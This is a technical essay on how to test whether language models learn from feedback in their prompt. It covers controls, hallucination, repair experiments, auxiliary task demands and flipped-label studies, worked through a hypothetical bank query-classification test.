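One objection to keeping only the successes is that the test becomes ordinary learning from worked examples. The software has already used the verdicts to remove the failures, so every attempt left in the prompt is correct and carries the same praise. The verdicts therefore no longer help the model tell one attempt from another. A model that ignored all feedback but could imitate examples would improve under Naive+.

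Monea and colleagues reply that the resemblance is "cosmetic", because the model still has to find the correct answers itself. If it never guesses the right category for a type of query, the prompt will never contain a correct example of that type. Gemini's difficulty with arbitrary labels shows that finding the answers is a real obstacle.

The reply shows that the whole system learns from feedback, but not that the model interprets the feedback. The researchers nearly concede this when they write that, once a model explores and the software filters out failures, conventional learning from demonstrations produces the strong results. Another control, which keeps only the successes as before but deletes the praise, would help settle the matter. If accuracy still reached about 66%, the filter would be the only part of the system that needs to use the feedback.

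The filter is enough if the bank only wants software that improves with use, but an evaluator has to keep the wrong answers in the prompt to test whether the model understands the feedback "wrong".

### Learning from errors

These models did badly when the wrong answers were left in the prompt. Failures alone raised Llama's accuracy on Banking77 by only four points under Stochastic, and lowered it under Naive. Adding the failures to the successes cut Stochastic's final accuracy from 66.0% to 45.8%.

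Part of the explanation is that a failure gives much less information than a success. If all 77 categories are equally likely, learning that an answer is right identifies the category, which gives log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits. Learning that it is wrong leaves 76 possibilities and gives only log₂ (77/76), or about 0.02 bits. The gap is smaller when the category names make most categories implausible. If only three are plausible, learning that an answer is wrong gives about 0.6 bits.

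But low information can't explain why the failures hurt performance, because a model that used them properly could ignore the uninformative ones. Some of the damage may have built up over the run, as early mistakes left fewer successes in the record. The models may also have treated rejected answers as examples to copy, which needs a separate test.

Monea and colleagues suggest that models might learn from errors only if they reason about them explicitly. The models they tested gave a category without a chain of thought. Song and colleagues kept failures in the prompt and reported improvement. In one of their tasks, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24, writing out its steps. However, the model was retrying the same puzzle, so a rejected answer was directly relevant to the next attempt, and the record of past attempts could include good ones as well as bad. Their result therefore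 doesn't isolate learning from errors, and neither do the Banking77 experiments.

An evaluator could isolate learning from errors with a much smaller task. It would have three arbitrary labels, and the record would contain two earlier attempts at the same type of query, each with a different label and each marked "wrong", so the third label must be correct. A model that can learn from errors should choose it nearly every time. But a model might also choose it just because it hasn't been tried, so the evaluator should run the same records with the verdicts removed. Running both versions with and without written reasoning would also test Monea and colleagues' explanation.

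### Withholding the material

In some tests, the model learns from a document and there are no verdicts to invert, so the evaluator can withhold the document instead. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control for CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks meant to be solvable only by learning from a text in the prompt. Experts invented some of the texts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material for others, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. In a typical task, the model must decide a case under the fictional law.

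GPT-5.1 scored highest of the ten models the researchers tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. When they removed the texts from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, it solved 0.9%. Almost all of its successes therefore depended on the texts rather than on prior knowledge or lucky guesses.

The control does not show why GPT-5.1 failed the other three-quarters of the tasks. Dou and colleagues did not measure how well people do, so CL-bench has a baseline but no ceiling. The scoring is also strict. Tasks have an average of 16.6 criteria, and missing one fails the whole task. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Some of the criteria concern format, and 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a format error. Many of those answers also had other faults, so correcting the format would not necessarily have made them pass.

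CL-bench also tests something broader than learning from feedback, because its texts include no feedback on the model's own attempts. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists a score for only one model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, which gives little indication of how the best current models would score.

More recent results come from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays an obscure, card-based board game ten times and keeps notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of the last two games. For the control, Epoch AI gives the model just two games and tells it to score as highly as possible from the start. The difference between the two scores measures what the eight practice games added.

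In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat, even over thirty games. A strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, leaving the models far below the expert's 20. They were evidently bad at using good advice as well as at working it out themselves, although a more detailed guide later helped them more.

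By October, newer models had begun to learn from the practice games. Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from them in one setting, and that other leading models gained two or three. These gains may still understate what the models can do. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, had criticised the test for eliciting too little learning and proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI agreed that its test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of the ability, but declined to add the step because it wants to know whether a model will keep its notes in order without being told to.

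## Finding out whether hallucination caused the failure

Suppose the bank's evaluator has now run the better test, and the model has failed it. Correct worked examples raise its accuracy to 85%, but its learning curve under feedback stays flat. The evaluator also let the model write a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, and some of those sentences are false. In one, the model writes that the bank accepted "lost card" for a similar query, although the record marks that answer "wrong".

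The false sentence may not have caused the failure. The model might have given the same answer without it. It might also have written the sentence because it couldn't work out what the feedback implied, in which case the hallucination is a result of the missing ability and correcting it will not help.

### How hallucination can block learning

A model may make a false claim and then invent support for it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before doing any working, and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, the researchers asked each model about its false claims, for instance whether 13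 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

This is good evidence that a model can make a false claim even when it has the relevant knowledge, though the percentages may be too high. Every claim the researchers checked this way was false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well without checking anything. An evaluator who uses the method should mix in some true claims.

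These models are old, and most current ones reason first, so they are less likely to commit to an answer early. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the errors sharply. But longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to build on a mistake. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about internet technical standards and planted three false statements in each. The model clearly rejected the errors in only 92 of 863 cases, and in 484 it consistently gave a hallucinated answer. Even in those 484, it had corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted statements. Much of the hallucination came from false facts the model introduced itself, about five per question, some made up to support what the question assumed.

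A model may also invent the observation it is supposed to learn from. In one question set from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt listed twelve flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The flights never did, but the models often described a route that included a flight missing from the list. The false sentence about "lost card" is the same kind of error, because the model replaced a real verdict with an invented one. If a model keeps its own notes, such an error can remain after the evidence against it is gone, as happened with false notes when models played Pokémon.

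Sometimes what a model learned in training outweighs the prompt, as in the car-wash errors described earlier. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of three open models to see how a fact in the prompt can fail to determine the answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of one rule or one piece of evidence, and recorded how the model's internal state differed between the two. When they added that difference to the model's state as it processed one prompt, the model behaved as if it had read the other in 98% of cases with rules and 81% with evidence. Comparison additions, which lacked the matching information, did this in only 8% to 34% of cases.

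The models therefore held the information in a form they could use. Its effect on the answer depended on how strongly the passage influenced a few critical words, and the researchers could reverse some wrong choices by strengthening that influence. They studied rules and documents rather than feedback on a model's own answers. If verdicts work the same way, the bank model could represent the verdict "wrong" internally and still write the category its training favours.

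Finally, a model may copy errors that remain in its prompt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first word, but their accuracy fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the prompt. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Using a larger model did not reduce this effect, but the errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

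In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the question again. On a set of geometry problems, this lowered the accuracy of those three models by an average of 37%. In three small open models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five repetitions of it lowered accuracy by 24% to 62%.

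The models were mostly copying the planted answer. On difficult science questions with four options, it made up at least 75% of the small models' wrong answers once it had appeared ten times. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, it would have made up a third. The researchers had picked the planted answer at random, so the models were not just returning to a mistake they already tended to make. A model's accuracy on a question beforehand also poorly predicted how well it would withstand the planted mistake.

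However, the prompts in these experiments didn't say that the earlier answers were wrong, so a model could reasonably treat an unchallenged answer as some evidence that it was correct. The experiments show that mistakes in a prompt can lead to more mistakes, but not whether this still happens when feedback points them out.

### Three models with the same score

A test score alone can't show whether hallucination caused a model's failures. Suppose a test has five steps and a single fabrication makes a run fail. Model A infers the right rule from feedback 90% of the time, but completes each step without fabricating anything only 80% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or 29%. Model B infers the rule only 30% of the time but never fabricates, so it scores 30%. Telling these scores apart would take tens of thousands of runs, and the difference still wouldn't show why either model failed.

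If a developer raises A's rate of avoiding fabrication from 80% to 98% per step, A's score rises to 0.9 × 0.98⁵, or 81%. The same intervention leaves B's score at 30%.

Fabrications in a transcript don't establish that hallucination caused the failure, even though A's transcripts contain them and B's do not. A third model, C, could infer the rule 30% of the time and make something up whenever it can't. Correcting what C made up would still leave it without the rule in those cases.

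| Model | Infers the rule | Runs with a fabrication | Score | Score once fabrication is rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 67% | 29% | 81% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Hallucination was holding back A but not C, even though about two-thirds of the runs from each model contained fabrications. An evaluator who read the transcripts might wrongly conclude that it was holding back both.

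Counting the false statements would not help much either. The calculation assumes that A is equally likely to fabricate at every step, but Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that one error makes the next more likely. If a transcript contains six false statements, the last five may therefore be consequences of the first.

Small differences in reliability also matter more as a run gets longer. Sinha and colleagues use the same multiplication to work out how long a task a model can complete. A model that is 80% reliable at each step will probably have fabricated something by the fourth step, while one that is 98% reliable reaches that point at the thirty-fifth. A model that looks incapable of learning over a long record may therefore be fairly good at inferring rules and only slightly too unreliable.

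### The repair test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot establish the cause of a failure, because a mistake may accompany failure without causing it. They cite a study of multi-agent AI systems in which failures to check work were also frequent in successful runs. They propose going back to a point partway through a run, changing only the history that the model sees, and letting the run continue.

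In the bank test, the evaluator could do this as follows:

1. Read failed and successful runs, and mark the first statement in each that contradicts the record.
2. Return to the marked statement in a failed run and continue from there several times without changing anything.
3. Correct the statement and continue the same number of times. This is the repair test.
4. Make a sham correction, which adds a similar amount of text but leaves the false statement alone, and continue again.
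5. Take a successful run, replace a true statement with a comparable falsehood, and continue from there.

The evaluator marks the first false statement because later ones may only repeat it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a long run, similarly identifies the step where a flawed strategy first appeared. This is easier in the bank test than in most tests because a program can check every statement about a past verdict against the record. However, asking for written reasoning may improve the answers, so the evaluator should compare these runs only with other runs that also ask for it.

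Continuing a failed run without any change shows how often it would have succeeded on another attempt anyway. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. When a model's output varies from run to run, that standard can be too lenient. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if it were continued unchanged. If the evaluator tries five useless replacements, at least one will succeed about 67% of the time, and the step will look responsible. It is safer to compare success rates with and without the correction.

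The continuation also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a test of tool use and restored each of them several times, with a fixed program making the choices instead of a language model. The restored copies agreed with one another, but in as many as 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run. The saved state had left out the position of a random-number generator, and once they restored that too, all 24 matched. The bank's software is simpler, and the main thing to hold fixed is the order of the queries. With a model that runs on a company's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, so the evaluator has to compare averages over many continuations. Twenty continuations of each version should be enough to detect an effect as large as model A's rise from 29% to 81%.

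The cleanest comparison uses the answer immediately after the correction, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a method for improving how agents manage their context, compares single decisions for the same reason. But learning includes improving on later queries, so the evaluator should also check whether the benefit lasts.

The correction should restate only what the record already contains, for example "The record marks 'lost card' as wrong for query 41", and should not name the right category.

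Even the plain correction gives the model extra help by picking out the relevant entry from hundreds. A good sham correction is therefore an equally long, true reminder about another entry. The evaluator can also add the reminder about query 41 to runs in which the model had made no false statement about that query. If accuracy rises just as much in those runs, the model's difficulty was finding the right entry.

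*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes a control of this kind. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8% when the step diagnosed as the cause of failure was repaired.

Repairing a random step raised it only to 18.3%, so about 3 of the 22 points could have come from repairing any step, faulty or not. GPT-4o wrote the repairs, so part of the remaining gain may come from its help with the task as well as from removing an error.

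Inserting a falsehood into a successful run tests whether this kind of error can do damage. The evaluator should place it in the model's own reasoning, because models treat a claim differently depending on who seems to have made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented wrong claims from a model's thoughts, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared in their own thoughts. If the evaluator puts the falsehood in a message from the bank, the model may be more likely to correct it, and hallucination may look less harmful than it is.

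If accuracy recovers after the real correction but not after the sham, the evaluator has good evidence that hallucination caused the failure in those runs. If accuracy does not recover after either, the result is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues edited their model's reasoning near the point where a hallucination began. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but the edits reversed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5% of cases, and the model often went on to make new false claims. A lack of recovery therefore rules out hallucination as the cause only if the model used the correction and did not then make new false claims.

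### Repeating a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used interventions like these to study copying when the prompt does mark the earlier attempt as a failure. It tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. In a simulated office, the models wrote short commands, known as calls, to use tools such as a calendar or a contact list. Each test item captured the point in a task just before a call that would fail, for example because it left out a required detail.

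Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the failed call before the attempt, and again once the prompt contained the call and its error message. Among a fixed set of four possible calls, the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. It would have fallen if the feedback had worked as intended.

To find out why, Gumaan kept the call in the prompt and changed only the response to it. A neutral acknowledgement, which reported neither success nor failure, produced most of the rise. By this measure, the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Making the error message shorter or more helpful, or telling the model not to repeat failed calls, made almost no difference.

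Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, measured in log-probability. The description might have helped because it was well written, so Gumaan also tried a version that recorded only that the first attempt had failed. This version worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call.

The repair did much less for the tasks themselves. Gumaan let one model with about 500 million weights work freely on 24 tasks:

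| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error stay in the prompt | 31% | 42% |
| A description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| The software deletes the attempt | 80% | 33% |

With so few tasks, the differences in the last column could be due to chance, but there is no sign that less repetition led to more success. Copying explained much of the repetition but not the model's failure on the tasks. Another obstacle was that the model often wrote prose where the software expected a call.

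Deleting the attempt made the model repeat its mistakes more because it restored the prompt that had produced them. The model always chose its most likely output, so it tended to make the same mistake again. An evaluator running a repair test should therefore correct a false statement, not just delete it.

The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to models much larger than those tested. The effect may be small or absent in the strongest current models. It is one possible explanation for why rejected answers in the record lowered accuracy in Monea and colleagues' experiments. Those models were several times larger, but they also answered without reasoning first.

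The evaluator at the bank can copy Gumaan's comparison but not the remedy, because replacing "lost card" with a note that "an earlier answer was wrong" would hide which category the feedback had ruled out. The evaluator can instead leave "lost card" in the record and follow it with "wrong" in one version and "recorded" in another. If the model repeats the category equally often in both, the verdict has no effect.

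The model may repeat a rejected answer without hallucinating. If it correctly reports that the bank rejected "lost card" and then answers "lost card" again, its report contains no false statement to correct.

### Correct feedback that models do not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against blaming hallucination too quickly. The study tested two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, all since replaced by stronger ones. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem in nine sets, which included competition mathematics, science and trivia. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and usually the full solution, if one existed. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

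Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On the competition mathematics, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the researchers' target, which was the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback. Another model classified the problems that Claude never solved, and it attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the set, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human readers checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them. The labels are therefore reliable as descriptions, but they do not establish a cause because they are based only on reading transcripts.

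Copying seems to explain part of the failure, but not all of it. Accuracy improved when the researchers had the software generate 25 answers and discard any that the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target.

Jiang and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Models did not resist feedback more on familiar topics, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. Problems that needed more reasoning steps produced little extra resistance, and different models kept failing on different questions.

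Jiang and colleagues measured a model's confidence by generating fifty answers to a question and checking how much they varied. Feedback barely helped when the model nearly always gave the same answer, but it helped much more when the answers varied. In an early version of their abstract, they listed overconfidence among the causes they had ruled out, but in the published version they report that confidence predicts resistance to feedback.

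That result is compatible with prior belief overriding the prompt, but a simpler explanation for some of it is that a model whose answers vary is more likely to reach the right one eventually just by retrying. Repeating the analysis with only the word "wrong" as feedback would show how much of the improvement comes from retrying.

The models' reports about their own use of feedback were also unreliable. They replied that they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, and that they would update their view more than 96% of the time, but they often failed to update it. An evaluator therefore learns little from asking a model whether it has understood. Zhang and colleagues' method is better because the evaluator asks about a specific claim and can check the answer.

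Models do use at least some of the feedback they receive. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared attempts to fix flawed responses with and without outside feedback. On material from real use, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Jiang and colleagues' models also improved, but they stopped improving before they had used everything the feedback offered. Hallucination is only one possible reason they stopped.

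### When hallucination is a symptom

Models like Model C, which make things up when they cannot infer the rule, may be common. If models learn to guess when they are uncertain, as Kalai and colleagues argue, they should make false statements most often where they lack an ability. This would also fit Lu and colleagues' results. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer, correcting one false claim does not supply that knowledge, and the model may make another false claim.

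The evaluator can test reading separately from learning. In one set of runs, the model only has to report the verdict on a given past query, with no new query to answer. If it often misreports verdicts here too, it has trouble reading the record regardless of how hard the learning is. If it reports them almost perfectly here and invents them only when it has to choose a category, it is more likely inventing them because it can't make the inference needed to choose.

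The evaluator can check more directly by supplying the correct verdicts at every step, so the model never has to recall them, and measuring how often it chooses the right category. This estimates the inference rate, which is 90% for model A and 30% for model C. As in the repair test, the evaluator must restate the verdicts without explaining what they imply.

Hallucination may explain only part of the failure. Suppose accurate reminders raise the bank model from 29% to 50%, a sham correction leaves it at 29%, and correct worked examples bring it to 85%. Hallucination would then account for 21 points of the 56-point gap. The rest might reflect a real weakness in learning from verdicts, or an obstacle the evaluator has not yet tested.

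Removing the effect of false statements can also restore one ability without supplying another. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations that contained planted mistakes. The models then answered much better in new conversations with such mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes had been suppressing an ability the models already had. But the training did not reliably make them better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts, which requires a model to find a better answer as well as avoid copying its mistake.

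## Testing weak models without overloading them

An evaluator who wants to know whether language models in general can learn from feedback may start with a small open model, because it is cheap to run for thousands of queries and researchers can inspect its weights. But if the small model fails the bank test, that is poor evidence about other models. A larger model may have an ability that the small one lacks. The small model may also have the ability but fail because it can't cope with the rest of the test. For the same reasons, failure by a checkpoint, a copy of a model that developers save partway through training, is poor evidence about other models.

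### The demand gap

Infants of six to nine months look towards familiar objects when they hear them named, well before they can say the words. Psychologists who relied on speech would have put the start of word learning too late. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether auxiliary demands, those a test makes beyond the ability it is meant to measure, also hurt weak language models more than strong ones. If a weak model lacked the ability, it should do badly on every version of a test.

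They used 13 base models, which have had only their initial training, with 1 to 70 billion weights. The models came from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral. Each of four tasks had two versions:

| Task | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies with grids of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the right answer a higher probability than the other options |
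| Trick problems | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability as the passage continues |
| Grammar | Answer a question about which of two sentences is better | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Both versions give the model the same problem and differ only in the scoring method.

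A test can place fewer demands on a model without being more lenient. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder but still tests arithmetic, while turning the sums into word problems also tests reading.

Hu and Frank call the difference in performance between the two versions the demand gap, and measure it mainly in log odds. If a model gets a share *p* of the items right, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

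gap = ln [*p*ₗₒw / (1 − *p*ₗₒw)] − ln [*p*ₕᵢgₕ / (1 − *p*ₕᵢgₕ)]

where "low" and "high" refer to the demands. To take invented numbers, suppose a small model gets 60% right by choosing and 20% by writing. Its odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the gap is ln 1.5 − ln 0.25, or 1.79. A larger model that gets 90% and 80% has odds of 9 and 4, and a gap of 0.81. For word prediction, Hu and Frank instead took the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave the right word.

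The gap generally shrank as models grew. This interaction between method and model size was significant for analogies (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for the trick problems, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. For the Pythia models, the gap stayed roughly the same across sizes on every task except word prediction. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because Pythia had about a tenth as much training data as the other families.

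A large gap doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, because guessing can help more in one version of a task than in the other. A model that knows nothing will get about half of the trick problems right when there are two options, but almost none when it has to write the answer. Scores of 50% and 1% give a gap of 4.6, far larger than either gap in the example. Guessing may also account for part of the gap on the analogies. It can't explain the gap on grammar, where a guesser scores 50% in both versions, or on word prediction, which has no options. The grammar result was only just significant, so word prediction provides the strongest evidence.

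Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction. The model did better earlier in training on the less demanding versions of these tasks. On word prediction, the direct score soon levelled off at a high value, while the score from asking the model a question kept rising. An evaluator who saw only the second score might have thought that the model was still learning to predict words, when much of the improvement was in answering questions about them.

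Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a similar pattern in newer models, testing 17 from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". All 17 models beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two replies, and in the smaller models this worked better than asking a question. But some larger models did much better when asked to choose between the replies. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% this way, the highest score in the experiment.

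Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add capitals or bold type unprompted, so the probabilities of such sentences are a noisy measure. When he marked the emphasis with random symbols instead, scores based on probabilities fell further than scores based on asking the model to choose. An evaluator should therefore try both methods, since measuring probabilities can also hide an ability.

### Labels that mean the opposite

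Hu and Frank did not test in-context learning. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the examples in the prompt contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might label admiring film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", then end with a new review for the model to label. A model that follows the examples should label an admiring review "negative".

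In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test on six two-label tasks, usually with 16 examples of each label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score close to 0%. The score of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores fell only slightly and often stayed at or above 50%. The researchers concluded that only large models can override their prior knowledge.

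Their other main experiment supports a narrower conclusion. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", the medium-sized text-curie-001 got 94% of film reviews right. It did 74 percentage points worse with flipped labels. This model could therefore learn a mapping from its prompt, but had trouble when the labels already had the opposite meaning. That conflict is an auxiliary demand if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can learn labels at all, but it is the ability under test if the question is whether the prompt can override prior knowledge.

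With the easier labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest model in that family, text-ada-001, still got 80%, but it showed no ability to apply what it had learned to slightly different text. When the examples came from one collection of film reviews and the test reviews from another, its score dropped to 54%, or to 44% with the collections swapped. The score of text-curie-001 dropped only to 90%.

On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance when the labels were "foo" and "bar", while the model with 540 billion did well. Such a failure may have nothing to do with learning labels. The largest GPT-3 model was at chance on this task even with the true labels, so it may have been unable to judge the sentences. An evaluator needs the score with true labels before interpreting the other two scores.

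Small models also had trouble with the format, sometimes answering a question they were supposed to label. The smallest model in the Codex family learned the labels "foo" and "bar" less well when the prompt used words related to the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", instead of "Input" and "Output". Wei and colleagues suggest that such words encourage a small model to fall back on what it already associates with them.

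Training can also weaken this kind of learning. Versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions never scored below chance on flipped labels, although the original models did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels restored some of the ability lost in instruction training at every model size, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. A large model can therefore fail this test because of how it was trained.

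### Whether small models can follow flipped labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those labels always differ, so no model could score above zero.

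Krishna Kumar's other figures are more informative. With eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for about 52% of the items in two sets of film reviews. Without examples, it had labelled more than 90% of them correctly, so the flipped examples had a large effect but did not establish the new mapping. The prompt also told the model to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples, so a model that followed the instruction was arguably doing what it should.

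*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) found that seven models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights could all learn flipped labels. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, and the option with the highest score counted as the model's answer, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a failure. However, the study measured improvement over the same model without examples. Suppose there are two options and a model gives the normal label 80% of the time, so its accuracy on flipped labels starts at 20%. If the examples confuse it into answering at random, its accuracy rises to 50%, although it has learned no new mapping.

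Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide the best explanation of why small models end up near 50%. They gave four Qwen3 base models twelve labelled sentences, sometimes with ordinary labels such as "animal" and "food" and sometimes with the same labels exchanged. For each prompt they calculated a margin, the log probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meanings of the words favour the same answer. With exchanged labels they favour opposite answers. Half the sum of the two margins therefore estimates the pull of the examples, and half the difference estimates the pull of the meanings:

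| Weights | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Pull of examples | Pull of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the examples and the meanings of the words have about equally strong and opposite effects, so its answers to the exchanged labels would look like guesses even though the examples were affecting it. The largest model favours the exchanged label by a factor of nearly three (e^1.05). Gao and Gao found the same types of internal component at all four model sizes, with different strengths. The calculation assumes that the two effects add, and the experiments cover only two labels and models of up to 8 billion weights.

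The smallest Qwen model therefore had the ability, but the conflict hid it. Gao and Gao also found a small model, OLMo-2 1B, that seems to lack it. OLMo-2 1B never learned to label sentences from examples, because the components that match a new sentence to earlier ones never developed during training. It is larger than the smallest Qwen model, so size alone would not have shown which of the two could learn.

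A small model that ignores flipped labels might also be resisting noise. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, analysed a simplified network that learns a linear rule from *M* examples and can use only the *r* most important features of the input. If those features are enough for the task, a larger network that uses *r′* features makes an additional error of roughly

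(*r′* − *r*)(*S* + σ²) / *M*

where *S* is the strength of the signal and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. The larger network does worse because it also fits features that don't matter. This could explain why small models hold up well when only some of the labels are wrong. It is less convincing when every label is flipped, because those labels follow a consistent rule and a model that ignores them is missing something it could have learned.

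Larger models keep their advantage even when the test is less demanding. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping, and finds that only the ability to learn new mappings improves with size. Monea and colleagues used a fairly undemanding set-up, with restricted answers and verdicts in words, and performance still rose strongly with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Keeping only the successes in the prompt helped at every size, so the best way to test a small model was also the best way to test a large one.

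### A less demanding bank test

For a small model, the evaluator at the bank could first replace the 77 categories with a choice between two. The software gives the model a new query and a record, then compares the probabilities of "lost card" and "disputed charge" as the next words. The model doesn't have to recall the list of categories or format an answer. Longer names tend to get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Hu and Frank dealt with this on the trick problems by averaging over tokens. The evaluator can also measure the model's preference without the record and subtract it from the preference with the record.

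Labelling the options A and B instead adds another demand, because the model has to connect each letter with a category. The model may also favour whichever option comes first. Pasternak ran every item in both orders and combined the results, so a fixed preference for one position could not produce a correct answer.

Arbitrary labels don't conflict with words the model already knows. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, but more slowly than the usual ones. With flipped labels, the models remained less certain even when examples filled the prompt. A small model may still need one correct example of each arbitrary label, as Gemini did in the experiments described earlier.

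Next, the evaluator can shorten the record from two hundred entries to the four most similar to the new query. If the model learns from four entries but not from two hundred, the record was probably too long. Success with four would not show that the model can find the relevant entries itself. Runs with twenty and fifty entries would show roughly where the difficulty begins.

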